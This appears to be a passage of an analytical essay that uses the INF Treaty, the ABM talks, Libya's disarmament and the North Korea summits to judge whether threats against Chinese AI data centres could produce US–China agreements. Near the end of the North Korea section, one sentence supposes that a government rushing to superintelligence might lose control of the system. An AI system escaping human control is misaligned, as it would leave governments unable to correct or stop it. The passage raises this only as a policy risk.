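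In February 1987, Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the arms control package, which made a treaty on them possible. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him with an argument about American politics. Yakovlev wrote that the Republican right was strong and an election was coming, so if Gorbachev wanted a treaty with Reagan on long-range weapons, he had to sign one on intermediate-range missiles first. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) calls it surprising that Yakovlev did not argue from Soviet security.

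By the time Gorbachev made this crucial concession, he was also much less afraid of SDI, one of the two American weapons he had feared. Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the change partly to Soviet scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who didn't believe SDI would work, and partly to the trust that had grown at two summits.

More concessions followed. In March the Soviet Union proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", which went further than Washington was ready to accept. In April Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, although the treaty would cover only ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the meeting until he had agreed to this. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German landed a light aircraft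 in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and other opponents of the treaty.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, it was the first treaty to require the destruction of existing weapons instead of only limiting future ones.

| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | Soviet Union | United States |
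| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These missiles made up only 3 or 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The treaty let each side remove and keep the warheads, and it did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

### Strength, ideas, money or trust?

Some people credit the INF Treaty to Western military strength. The United States had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade until NATO deployed them, and the final terms were close to what Reagan had offered in 1981. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty removed "a pistol held to our head". According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed this threat, although many officers opposed including the shorter-range missiles.

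But the Pershings had been in place since 1983, and under Yuri Andropov and Chernenko they produced a stalemate. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than twenty years, wrote that Reagan's belligerence "backfired" because Soviet leaders dug in for a long confrontation. The main change between the walkout and the treaty was the leader in Moscow, so the missiles were clearly not enough to produce an agreement, though they may still have been necessary.

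Another explanation is a change in Soviet ideas about security, some of which predated Reagan's presidency. Soviet war plans assumed that troops could advance 150 kilometres a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that they could not cover even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine kept such doubts out of official policy until Gorbachev took power. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders learned of new ideas about security through contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. This fits the decision of February 1987 well. Earlier that month the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, had argued for a separate missile treaty at a forum in Moscow and discussed the idea privately with two American scientists. Savranskaya and Blanton doubt that the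 speech was decisive, because Gorbachev's papers point to advisers such as Yakovlev.

Gorbachev also came to understand why the West feared his forces. In March 1987, Margaret Thatcher told him that Soviet forces in Europe, together with memories of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened people in the West, and he brought this up repeatedly in the Politburo. Jervis's spiral model would predict that understanding an adversary's fear makes compromise easier, though Gorbachev gained this understanding through a frank conversation rather than a threat.

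Economic strain explains Gorbachev's general wish to end the arms race better than it explains this treaty. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in January 1986 that the country had to escape the burden of the arms race in order to revive. George Mason University's Center for History and New Media likewise says economic weakness led to Gorbachev's later unilateral cuts to Soviet forces. But the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles it gave up in 1987, and the Oka was expensive to destroy.

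American reassurance is harder to assess because American negotiators offered few concessions. Gorbachev complained that they were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". He seems instead to have been reassured by meeting Reagan and finding that Reagan truly wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker consider trust essential to the treaty, but add that trust would not have developed unless both sides had an interest in it.

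NATO's missile deployment did a lot to shape the terms of the treaty but much less to bring it about. Gorbachev made some cuts unilaterally, so he would probably have sought large cuts even without the deployment, though he would have had much less reason to destroy every SS-20. If he or someone like him had not been in power, both sides would probably have kept their missiles in Europe for years.

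The INF Treaty also let Soviet inspectors watch the Pershing missiles being cut up, so they could see that the threat had ended. A promise to end a sabotage threat would be harder to verify, because Beijing could not watch Washington give up any secret access to Chinese data centres.

### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

The idea of building a weapon to trade it away was familiar well before the Pershings. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, argued that such defences would only lead each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied angrily that defending one's people was moral.

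That September McNamara announced an American missile defence system. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to keep paying for it, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister said his government was ready to discuss limits on such systems. Supporters of bargaining chips have often cited this timing. Three days is too short for the vote to have changed such an important Soviet policy, though Soviet leaders had known for months that the programme was coming.

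President Nixon redesigned the American missile defense system in 1969 to protect missile silos and called it Safeguard. The vice president's tie-breaking vote saved it in the Senate that August. Administration officials then told doubtful senators that cancelling it would leave American negotiators with nothing to trade.

Safeguard soon made a deal harder to reach. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed that each country defend only its capital, and the Soviet delegation accepted almost at once. But the United States was building Safeguard around missile silos far from Washington, and the administration didn't want to give up those sites. It withdrew the proposal, and two more years of talks followed. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 amendment reduced the limit to one site. The United States finished its site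 in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

Evangelista gives much of the credit for the change in Soviet policy to years of meetings in which American scientists argued against missile defence to their Soviet counterparts. This account is compatible with the bargaining-chip account. Scientists could explain why a race in missile defences would be futile, while the American programme gave Soviet leaders reason to worry about such a race against a country with better electronics. If the United States had built nothing, Moscow would have had little reason to sign a treaty that limited only its own system. Even without a treaty, though, it might not have built many more interceptors than it did, since they were costly and unlikely to stop a large attack.

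The same negotiations show how a bargaining chip can become too valuable to trade. American engineers had developed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, justified mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual halt. The administration then offered a ban with on-site inspections, which it knew Moscow disliked. The Soviet Union offered a ban on production that would have let it continue testing and catch up. Neither side accepted the other's offer, and the United States deployed its first such missiles that June.

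The ABM Treaty removed most of the defences that these warheads were supposed to defeat, but by then the armed services wanted the warheads for other reasons. The Soviet Union put its own on larger missiles in the mid-1970s, and Americans spent the next decade worrying that the Soviet warheads could destroy their missile silos. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences earlier.

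A government that built a giant AI data centre partly to use in bargaining would take the same risk. The data centre's owners would have even stronger reasons to keep it because, unlike a missile silo, it can earn billions and help to design the next AI system.

### Threats against Libya's weapons programmes

Muammar Qaddafi began seeking nuclear weapons in 1970, soon after taking power in Libya, and later built chemical weapons. The United States wanted to punish his support for terrorism, and for years also wanted to overthrow him. Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, and Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* (2006) record how Libya responded when the pressure rose.

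| When | Pressure | What Libya did about its weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | American aircraft bombed one of Qaddafi's homes and other targets after a terrorist attack in Berlin | Continued its nuclear research and hid more of it |
| 1990 | Qaddafi feared an American attack on the Rabta chemical weapons plant | Faked a fire there and suspended production, but continued the chemical programme |
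| 1996 | The American defence secretary said the United States would not let a plant near Tarhuna begin production | Halted construction, but continued its nuclear programme |
| 2001 | President Bush sent word that he would destroy the weapons if Qaddafi did not give them up | Paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani smuggler of nuclear technology, at least $100 million for a plant to enrich uranium |
| October 2003 | The United States and Britain seized a shipment of centrifuge parts and told Libya privately | Admitted American and British experts within two weeks |
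| December 2003 | American troops in Iraq captured Saddam Hussein | Hesitated over an almost finished deal until Tony Blair telephoned |

The threats of 1990 and 1996 most closely resemble threats against particular data centres. Each stopped work at the targeted plant, which may have been worth doing, but neither ended the wider programme. Bush's message of 2001 was broader and, after the attacks of 11 September, easy to believe. Qaddafi began helping the United States against terrorists, but he also bought more nuclear equipment. Pauly thinks he bought it as insurance because he expected Washington to attack him whatever he did.

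The seizure of October 2003 was a kind of sabotage because it deprived Libya of equipment it had paid for. It worked unusually well because the Americans and British handled it discreetly. Qaddafi's son Seif later said their silence had convinced his father that they were not looking for an excuse to invade. A public announcement might easily have had the opposite effect. John Bolton, an American official who did not know about the talks, had been planning a press conference.

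### Did the Iraq war persuade Qaddafi?

The prospect of an invasion of Iraq is a more plausible cause of Qaddafi's decision to give up his weapons than Saddam's capture. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, reports that on 20 March 2003, the day the war began, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with Libya's offer to talk. Libya had therefore made the offer before the invasion, but American troops had been gathering in Kuwait for months, and Qaddafi could see that war was coming. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Qaddafi gave up his weapons five days after Saddam's capture. The capture can't explain the decision, because Libyan officials had already shown foreign experts their nuclear equipment and a warhead design earlier that month.

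At secret talks in May 1999, Libyan officials had already offered to end their weapons programmes, according to Martin Indyk, who led the American side. The Clinton administration wanted to settle the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing first and did not pursue the offer. This is good evidence that Libya was willing to bargain before anyone threatened to invade Iraq, but it does not show that Libya would have kept its word, since it went on ordering centrifuges for several years.

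Qaddafi's private remarks suggest that the Iraq war frightened him but also made him warier of admitting to weapons of mass destruction (WMD). "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. He believed that the Americans had used such weapons as a pretext against Saddam and might do the same to him. He asked the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, whether he could trust Bush. In his final call with Blair, he worried about looking as if he had surrendered and about being attacked once he admitted to the weapons.

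Libyan officials later denied that they had acted out of fear. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several in 2005 and 2006 and reports in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that they felt humiliated by the suggestion. They had an obvious reason to deny it. The Americans who dealt with them saw a mixture of motives. Kappes thought Libya wanted Western education, investment in its oil industry and an ally against Islamic extremists. He also thought the quick American victory in Afghanistan had deeply impressed the Libyans.

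The Iraq war may have influenced American decisions as much as Libyan ones. Tobey writes that years of evasion in Iraq, ending in war, had frustrated Bush and Blair, and that Libya seemed to offer a different path. Within a week of the invasion, they agreed to test Qaddafi's offer. Libya had made much the same offer to the Clinton administration in 1999, but the administration put it off.

### Sanctions, promises and Libya's own politics

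The Carnegie Endowment (2004) attributes Libya's concessions to sanctions. The United States had imposed them since the 1980s, and the United Nations added its own in 1992. By the mid-1990s, with oil prices low and the economy badly run, Libya had inflation of up to 50 percent and unemployment of about 30 percent, and Qaddafi had survived an attempted coup. But Libya made its biggest concession as the economic pressure was easing. The UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999, and Libya's oil income had roughly doubled since 1998.

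Jentleson and Whytock explain this by what Libya still stood to gain. American companies had built much of its oil industry, and American sanctions kept out the parts it needed. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for them. By then Qaddafi had sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West. Jentleson and Whytock call the pro-investment officials "transmission belts" because they carried outside pressure to the leader. In the 1980s Libya's hardline revolutionary committees had blocked such pressure, and the 1986 air raid had strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals.

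Jentleson and Whytock also argue that pressure worked only after the United States reduced its demands. Under Reagan, the real American aim was to overthrow Qaddafi, and no threat could have persuaded him to accept that. After 1998, Washington tied each reward to a specific concession. The UN suspended its sanctions when Libya handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, but American sanctions would end only when Libya ended its weapons programmes. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that military force was a factor, but "probably not the most important one".

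The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact but did not get one before they disarmed. Instead they got letters and promises from Bush and Blair. These did little to protect Qaddafi in 2011, when NATO helped overthrow him, and North Korea has since cited his fall as a warning, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. But for a few months in 2003, the promises were believable enough. It also helped that Bush and Blair kept the talks secret from people who might have wrecked them. Bolton, who was in charge of arms control at the State Department, learned of the deal only around the time it became public, and Israel was not told at all.

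Libya would probably still have traded its weapons programmes for an end to American sanctions if nobody had threatened force, though perhaps later and after more haggling over inspections. It would probably have kept the programmes if it had faced threats without promises, as it did in 1986 and 2001. These judgements can't be very firm, because they concern a single ruler whose government records may not have survived the 2011 war.

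Libya also had less to give up than its leaders thought. In 2003, Seif and the head of the nuclear programme believed they were about five years from a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer considers this unrealistic, because Libya had too few trained people to run the equipment it bought. Giving up the programme meant letting Americans take that equipment away. The United States and China have built their AI industries with their own engineers, and depend on those industries for much more than weapons. Either country would be giving up far more than Libya did, and a promise to lift sanctions would probably not be enough in return.

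## Did "fire and fury" bring North Korea to the Singapore summit?

Unlike Libya, which gave up equipment it could barely use, North Korea already had nuclear bombs when President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" in August 2017. It was also close to having a missile that could carry one to the United States. Ten months later, Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, in Singapore. American officials said pressure had led Kim to negotiate. People who expect threats to produce talks about AI could cite this case as evidence.

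### From threats to talks

In his New Year address for 2017, Kim said that North Korea was in the final stage of preparing to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Trump tweeted the next day, "It won't happen!" By the end of March the new administration had settled on "maximum pressure", which meant tightening sanctions until North Korea gave up its nuclear weapons, and considering a preventive attack if nothing else worked. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* records most of what followed.

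| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 2017 | North Korea tests its first two ICBMs |
| 5 August | The UN Security Council bans North Korean exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 8 August | Trump warns that further North Korean threats will meet "fire and fury" |
| 28 August–15 September | North Korea fires two missiles over Japan and, between them, conducts its sixth and largest nuclear test |
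| 11 September | The Security Council bans North Korean textile exports and caps fuel imports |
| 19–23 September | Trump threatens to "totally destroy" North Korea if it forces the United States to defend itself, and American bombers fly near its coast |
| 29 November | North Korea tests a larger ICBM, and Kim declares his nuclear force complete |
| December | A British newspaper reports American plans for a limited "bloody nose" strike, and the Security Council cuts refined fuel imports by nearly 90 percent |
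| 1 January 2018 | Kim offers to send a delegation to the Winter Olympics in South Korea |
| 8 March | South Korean envoys bring Trump an invitation from Kim, and he accepts |
| 21 April | Kim suspends nuclear and long-range missile tests |
| 12 June | Trump and Kim meet in Singapore |

Trump's warning of 8 August was a deterrent threat. He demanded that North Korea stop threatening the United States and did not mention giving up weapons. North Korea then announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. Kim put the plan off a few days later, so the threat may have had some effect. But he may never have meant to carry it out, and two weeks later he fired a missile over Japan instead.

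### Four explanations for Kim's change of course

*North Korea's Shift to Diplomacy in 2018* (Aoki, 2019) compares four possible reasons for Kim's turn to diplomacy. Kim may have feared an American attack or needed relief from sanctions. He may have planned all along to negotiate once he had a missile that could reach the United States. Or South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, who wanted better relations, may have drawn him into talks.

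| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of attack | Testing slows as the threats grow | Testing continued through the worst threats, but stopped before the new missile was reliable |
| Sanctions | Kim puts the economy ahead of his weapons, and talks follow a fall in trade | Trade fell sharply in late 2017, but Kim passed up a chance to make new sanctions less likely |
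| Completed deterrent | Kim ignores every offer until he declares his missile ready, then talks but keeps his weapons | He did roughly this |
| South Korean mediation | Kim responds soon after Seoul makes an offer | He ignored Moon's offers for six months |

A lot of the evidence fits all four explanations. By January 2018 Trump had made his threats, the UN had imposed its sanctions, North Korea had tested its missile and Moon had issued his invitation, so the order of events can't show which of them mattered. North Korea complained often about American bombers and sanctions, which shows that both worried its leaders, but not that either changed their plans.

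Kim's behaviour between June and November 2017 is more revealing, because he accepted none of the offers he received while the threats and sanctions were building up. Moon invited North Korea to the Olympics in June, China and Russia proposed that North Korea stop its tests while the United States and South Korea stopped their military exercises, and a senior Chinese official visited Pyongyang in mid-November. But Kim reached out to Seoul less than five weeks after declaring his nuclear force complete. He had announced the goal of completing it in January 2017, and North Korean officials had repeatedly said it was getting closer, so he didn't invent it afterwards to save face.

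Kim made the Olympic offer in a speech that also called for mass production of warheads and missiles. He probably would not have called for this if threats had persuaded him to give up his weapons, though he might have if he was preparing to bargain.

An incident in July also counts against the sanctions explanation. Russia told the Security Council that North Korea's new missile was not an ICBM, which made it harder for the United States to win support for new sanctions. North Korea had only to keep quiet to benefit, but its state news agency published an attack on Russia for doubting that the missile was an ICBM.

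### What pressure may have changed

The best evidence that pressure worked is that Kim stopped testing early. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thought North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests before it could reliably hit the American mainland. Kim may have declared success because further tests had become too dangerous or too costly. Aoki considers this possible, but points out that Kim may have wanted only a missile that appeared to work, since even one that might fail would make Washington hesitate.

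Pressure may also have made Kim hurry. North Korea tested its first ICBM less than two months after the first successful flight of a smaller missile with the same type of engine, and a larger ICBM four months after that. Aoki thinks the threats may have sped up the programme they were meant to stop, but nobody knows what schedule Kim would have followed without them. Mazarr predicts that a country whose AI projects are under threat would also speed them up.

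The trade figures don't settle whether sanctions drove Kim to talk. China bought most of North Korea's exports, and Chinese customs data show that these purchases fell by about a third in 2017 and by nearly 90 percent in 2018. Most of the fall in annual purchases therefore came after Kim had moved toward talks. But purchases in December 2017 were already about 80 percent lower than a year earlier, and Kim could foresee further losses.

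Even some supporters of sanctions were cautious about claiming success. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, wrote in a 2019 report that the administration had not yet fully implemented maximum pressure when Kim turned to talks, and that progress on his weapons may have given him the confidence to negotiate. In *Kim, the economy and why UN sanctions did not bring North Korea*, published in the *South China Morning Post*, Lee found that sanctions had held back economic growth but that the country's finances seemed to be stabilising. Sanctions probably influenced Kim's later demands more than his decision to attend the first meeting.

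South Korean mediation explains how the talks came about better than why Kim wanted them. A commentary in Common Dreams (2018), a progressive American news site, said Moon's commitment to peace was apparently the biggest single reason for Kim's reversal, but that can't explain why Kim ignored him for six months. Moon did help arrange the talks. He persuaded Trump to postpone military exercises until after the Olympics, and his envoys carried Kim's invitation to the White House. Trump's threats may have helped indirectly by giving Moon a reason to hurry, since a war would have devastated South Korea.

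Kim's November missile test may also have influenced Washington. About two weeks later, Secretary of State Rex Tillerson offered to meet North Korean officials before they had agreed to give anything up. "We can talk about the weather if you want to," he said, according to DW, the German broadcaster. By mid-January he was again insisting that North Korea first show it was committed to disarming. Sigal (2020) describes North Korea as practising its own coercive diplomacy, using missile tests as leverage. If that is right, each government could conclude from the Singapore summit that its own threats had worked.

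### How close was war?

The journalist Bob Woodward interviewed many of the American officials involved. His book *Rage* reports that the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, feared a slide into a nuclear war that would "incinerate a couple million people", as The Japan Times (2020) recounts. This is good evidence that American officials were frightened, but it doesn't show that Kim was.

People often cite Kim's remark to Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, that the two countries had been "very close" to war as evidence of how Kim saw the threats. Kazianis's *North Korea and Trump* quotes the remark from Woodward's book and places it in 2017, but Pompeo first met Kim in the spring of 2018. By then Kim was preparing for a summit and had good reason to let Trump believe that the threats had impressed him. A *Washington Examiner* article, *Has Kim Jong-un Really Changed His Tune?*, claims that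 North Korean air defences failed to detect American bombers until the last moment in September 2017, and suggests that this frightened Kim. It doesn't name its source.

The UN's political chief, Jeffrey Feltman, provides better evidence because he visited Pyongyang in December 2017, before Kim announced any change. In more than 15 hours of talks, senior officials told him it was important to prevent war, according to iNFOnews' *UN official*. He urged them to signal that they were ready to talk, and Kim did so within a month. But Feltman arrived a week after the ICBM test, so his account also fits the explanation that North Korea was ready to negotiate because it had finished its missile.

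Another of Woodward's stories shows how easily the threats could have caused a war by accident. Trump drafted a tweet saying that the families of American troops would leave South Korea. Mother Jones' *Trump Almost Sent a Tweet That Could Have Signaled War* reports that North Korea told Washington through a back channel that it would take such a tweet as a sign of imminent attack. Trump never sent it. Anyone who credits the threats with producing a summit should also count the risk of war, even though no war happened.

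The completed deterrent best explains why Kim turned to diplomacy, and Aoki reaches the same conclusion. Fear and sanctions may have led him to declare the missile finished sooner than his engineers would have liked. If so, the threats may partly explain the date of the summit, but they explain much less of Kim's willingness to hold one.

### The "Libya model"

In August 2017 Tillerson said the United States did not want to overthrow Kim and was not looking for a reason to send troops into the North, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Negotiations with North Korea* (2018). But Pompeo had hinted only weeks earlier that he would like to see Kim gone, and Trump's threats that autumn made Tillerson's assurances harder to believe.

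On 29 April 2018 John Bolton, who had just become Trump's national security adviser, said in a television interview that the administration had the "Libya model" of 2003 and 2004 in mind. He meant that North Korea would quickly hand over its entire programme and allow full inspections before receiving most of the rewards. But to North Koreans, Libya was the country whose leader had disarmed and then died in a NATO-backed uprising.

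In mid-May North Korea cancelled a meeting with South Korea and threatened to cancel the summit, blaming Bolton's remark and a joint American and South Korean air exercise. Trump tried to calm things down by saying that Libya was not the model and that Kim would have strong protections. But he added that Kim would probably meet Qaddafi's fate without a deal, and Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning a few days later. A senior North Korean diplomat, Choe Son Hui, called Pence's remarks stupid and raised the prospect of a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown". Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May.

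Pence was trying to make an ordinary conditional threat, in which Kim would be safe if he made a deal and in danger if he didn't. But Qaddafi had made such a deal, so the comparison gave Kim a reason not to comply, and the more vividly American officials described Qaddafi's end, the less credible their promise of safety became. Pauly's assurance dilemma usually concerns the threatening state's general power and reputation, but in this case a single badly chosen comparison was enough to undermine the promise.

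The damage did not last, because both leaders wanted the meeting. The day after the cancellation, North Korea said it was willing to talk at any time. Moon met Kim at the border on 26 May, and on 1 June Trump announced that the summit would go ahead. Supporters of pressure could fairly point out that Kim's government softened its tone as soon as Trump cancelled the summit. But losing a summit is a much milder threat than losing a war, and Kim could respond to it without believing any promise about his survival. After Bolton left the administration in 2019, Trump said the Libya remark had set the talks back badly.

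### What the summit delivered

The Singapore statement did not define denuclearization, set a timetable or provide for inspections.

| What the statement promised | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| New relations between the two countries | More meetings, but no diplomatic relations |
| A lasting peace on the Korean peninsula | The two Koreas removed some border posts and created no-fly zones, but no peace treaty followed |
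| North Korea would "work toward complete denuclearization" | It went on making material for bombs |
| American security guarantees | The United States cancelled several military exercises but never agreed on formal guarantees |
| The return of the remains of American soldiers | North Korea sent back 55 boxes in July 2018 |

The most useful limit was the halt to testing, which was not in the summit statement. Kim had announced it in April, and in May he had blown up the tunnels at his nuclear test site in front of journalists but no nuclear experts. The halt kept North Korea from perfecting its long-range missiles, and foreign governments could check it with radar and earthquake sensors without entering the country. After the summit, Trump announced that he would suspend large military exercises with South Korea. Together these steps closely resembled the freeze that China and Russia had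 proposed in 2017 and Tillerson had rejected as recently as January 2018.

Kim was willing to meet foreign leaders, and held 12 summits with them in 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea*, a chronology of the period. But when Pompeo, by then secretary of state, went to Pyongyang in July 2018 to discuss the details of disarmament, the North Korean foreign ministry called his demands "robber-like".

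Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Trump said Kim had demanded an end to all sanctions in return, while the North Korean foreign minister said he had asked for only some of them. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because North Korea wanted relief from five of eleven UN resolutions, and those five contained most of the sanctions hurting its economy. Trump urged Kim to "go all in" and give up everything at once, and the two left without an agreement.

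*From Singapore to Hanoi and Beyond* argues that the real obstacle was that the two governments wanted incompatible futures for the peninsula, not the size of the deal. It also notes that the United States would lift UN sanctions only if North Korea gave up chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

Yongbyon was also not North Korea's only nuclear site. In 2018 journalists and researchers identified Kangson, a suspected uranium enrichment plant near Pyongyang, which American intelligence had been watching for more than ten years. A deal on Yongbyon alone would have left Kangson running. To be sure of finding all such sites, the United States needed a full list from North Korea, but American planners could also have used that list to choose bombing targets. Washington had agreed in November 2018 to put off asking for it.

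### North Korea after Hanoi

North Korea resumed testing short-range missiles in May 2019, and Trump played down the tests. A day of talks in Sweden that October ended without agreement. Kim announced on 1 January 2020 that he no longer felt bound by his halt to nuclear and long-range tests, and in early 2022 North Korea began testing ICBMs again.

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons, which Kim said had made its nuclear status irreversible. The law allows North Korea to strike first if it believes an attack on its leaders is imminent. It also calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. Kim had several reasons to want such a law, including South Korea's plans to target his government, but the American talk in 2017 of killing North Korea's leaders can only have strengthened the case for it.

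When Trump took office in January 2017, analysts thought North Korea had enough material for 13 to 21 nuclear weapons. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), North Korea has now assembled about 60 and has material for at least 30 more. Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026. The next day South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120, as reported in The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

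Trump has recently tried reassurance. That August he ordered the Pentagon to cut short exercises with South Korea, calling the message they sent to Pyongyang "totally inappropriate and hostile", according to The Korea Times' *Trump says N. Korea has 57 nuclear weapons, plans to meet Kim* (2026). He hoped to see Kim during his trip to China in November, but Kim stayed in North Korea. Cho (2026), in South Korea's *Segye Ilbo*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a last-minute approach failed because Kim set conditions Washington could not accept.

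The report did not say what the conditions were. *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026) quotes the Oxford scholar Edward Howell, who says Kim will talk only if the United States first accepts North Korea as a nuclear state. In *Chances of Trump-Kim meeting at APEC grow slim* (Yi, 2026), the South Korean scholar Moon Chung-in says distrust left over from Hanoi is another obstacle. Kim can now refuse both threats and friendly gestures more easily than he could in 2017, because he has several times as many weapons.

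### The 1994 crisis

An earlier crisis over Yongbyon did produce a verified limit. In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed spent fuel from its reactor there, with enough plutonium in it for about five bombs. The Clinton administration asked the UN for sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, thought the strike would destroy the site but could well start a war, and did not recommend it.

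On 16 June President Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending more troops to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung, the grandfather of Kim Jong Un, had told Carter that he would freeze the nuclear programme and let inspectors stay. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return it would get two reactors less suited to making bombs, 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready, and a formal assurance that the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against it.

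Pressure probably helped persuade Kim Il Sung to concede, since he could see American reinforcements arriving and sanctions approaching. But he had been inviting Carter since 1991, and the visit let him concede to a respected guest rather than to an ultimatum. The agreement also offered him a good deal. The pressure, the visit and the offer all came within a few weeks, so we can't tell from this case whether the threat or the visit would have worked alone.

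The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. During that time North Korea secretly began work on uranium enrichment, and the promised reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of cheating and stopped fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon. *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on North Korea, describes the view that North Korea was pushed to build a stronger deterrent when the United States abandoned the framework. Others reply that the enrichment work shows North Korea never meant to stop pursuing nuclear weapons. North Korea may have wanted both the agreement's benefits and some insurance against its collapse.

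The United States threatened force in both 1994 and 2017, but it asked for much less in 1994. It wanted a freeze at one known site from a country that had not yet tested a nuclear bomb, and it named a specific reward for each step. By 2018 it wanted North Korea to surrender a finished arsenal and trust that the rewards would follow. This supports Abecassis's preference for drawing lines early in an AI project, when a government has less to give up.

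### A weak state with a weapon it could test

The United States could put far more pressure on North Korea than it could on China. The Security Council was able to ban most North Korean exports because China, North Korea's main customer, agreed. China could veto any similar ban on its own exports. It could also respond to American sabotage by attacking American data centres, while North Korea's main response to a strike would have been a war that might destroy the country. Kim also gained prestige from meeting an American president, whereas a Chinese leader can get such a meeting without making concessions.

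North Korea's missile tests were also easy to observe. The ICBM it launched in November 2017 flew for 53 minutes, and foreign radar tracked it all the way. After that flight, Kim could plausibly announce that his program was complete. Because launches were so visible, other governments could later see easily whether he was keeping his promise to stop testing. AI developers, by contrast, can test a system indoors without anyone outside noticing. They also have no agreed test that would show them or their rivals that the work was complete.

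If Kim waited to negotiate until he had finished his deterrent, a government under threat over AI might likewise rush to finish before it agreed to talk. Kim still had reasons to negotiate afterwards, because a few dozen warheads could protect him but not end the sanctions. A government that finished a superintelligence first might no longer need anything from its rivals, and if it had lost control of the system in its hurry, it would have nothing left to offer them.

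## Has talk of attacking AI data centres damaged US–China negotiations so far?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has openly threatened the other's AI projects the way Trump threatened North Korea. The nearest thing came four weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, when a Washington think tank discussed bombing Chinese data centres. The visit went ahead, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the proposal did not come from a government and the two sides had been preparing to talk since the spring.

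### From the Beijing summit to a plan for talks

According to *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, President Biden and Xi began a formal dialogue on AI in California in November 2023. In 2024 both governments announced that humans would keep authority over nuclear launches.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit promised "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an autumn visit by Xi to Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* warned that the two governments meant different things by strategic stability. The summit also produced a Board of Trade, but this appeared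 to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped put AI on a more pragmatic footing.

By 21 July, US and Chinese officials were expected to meet in September, shortly before Xi's visit, for the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

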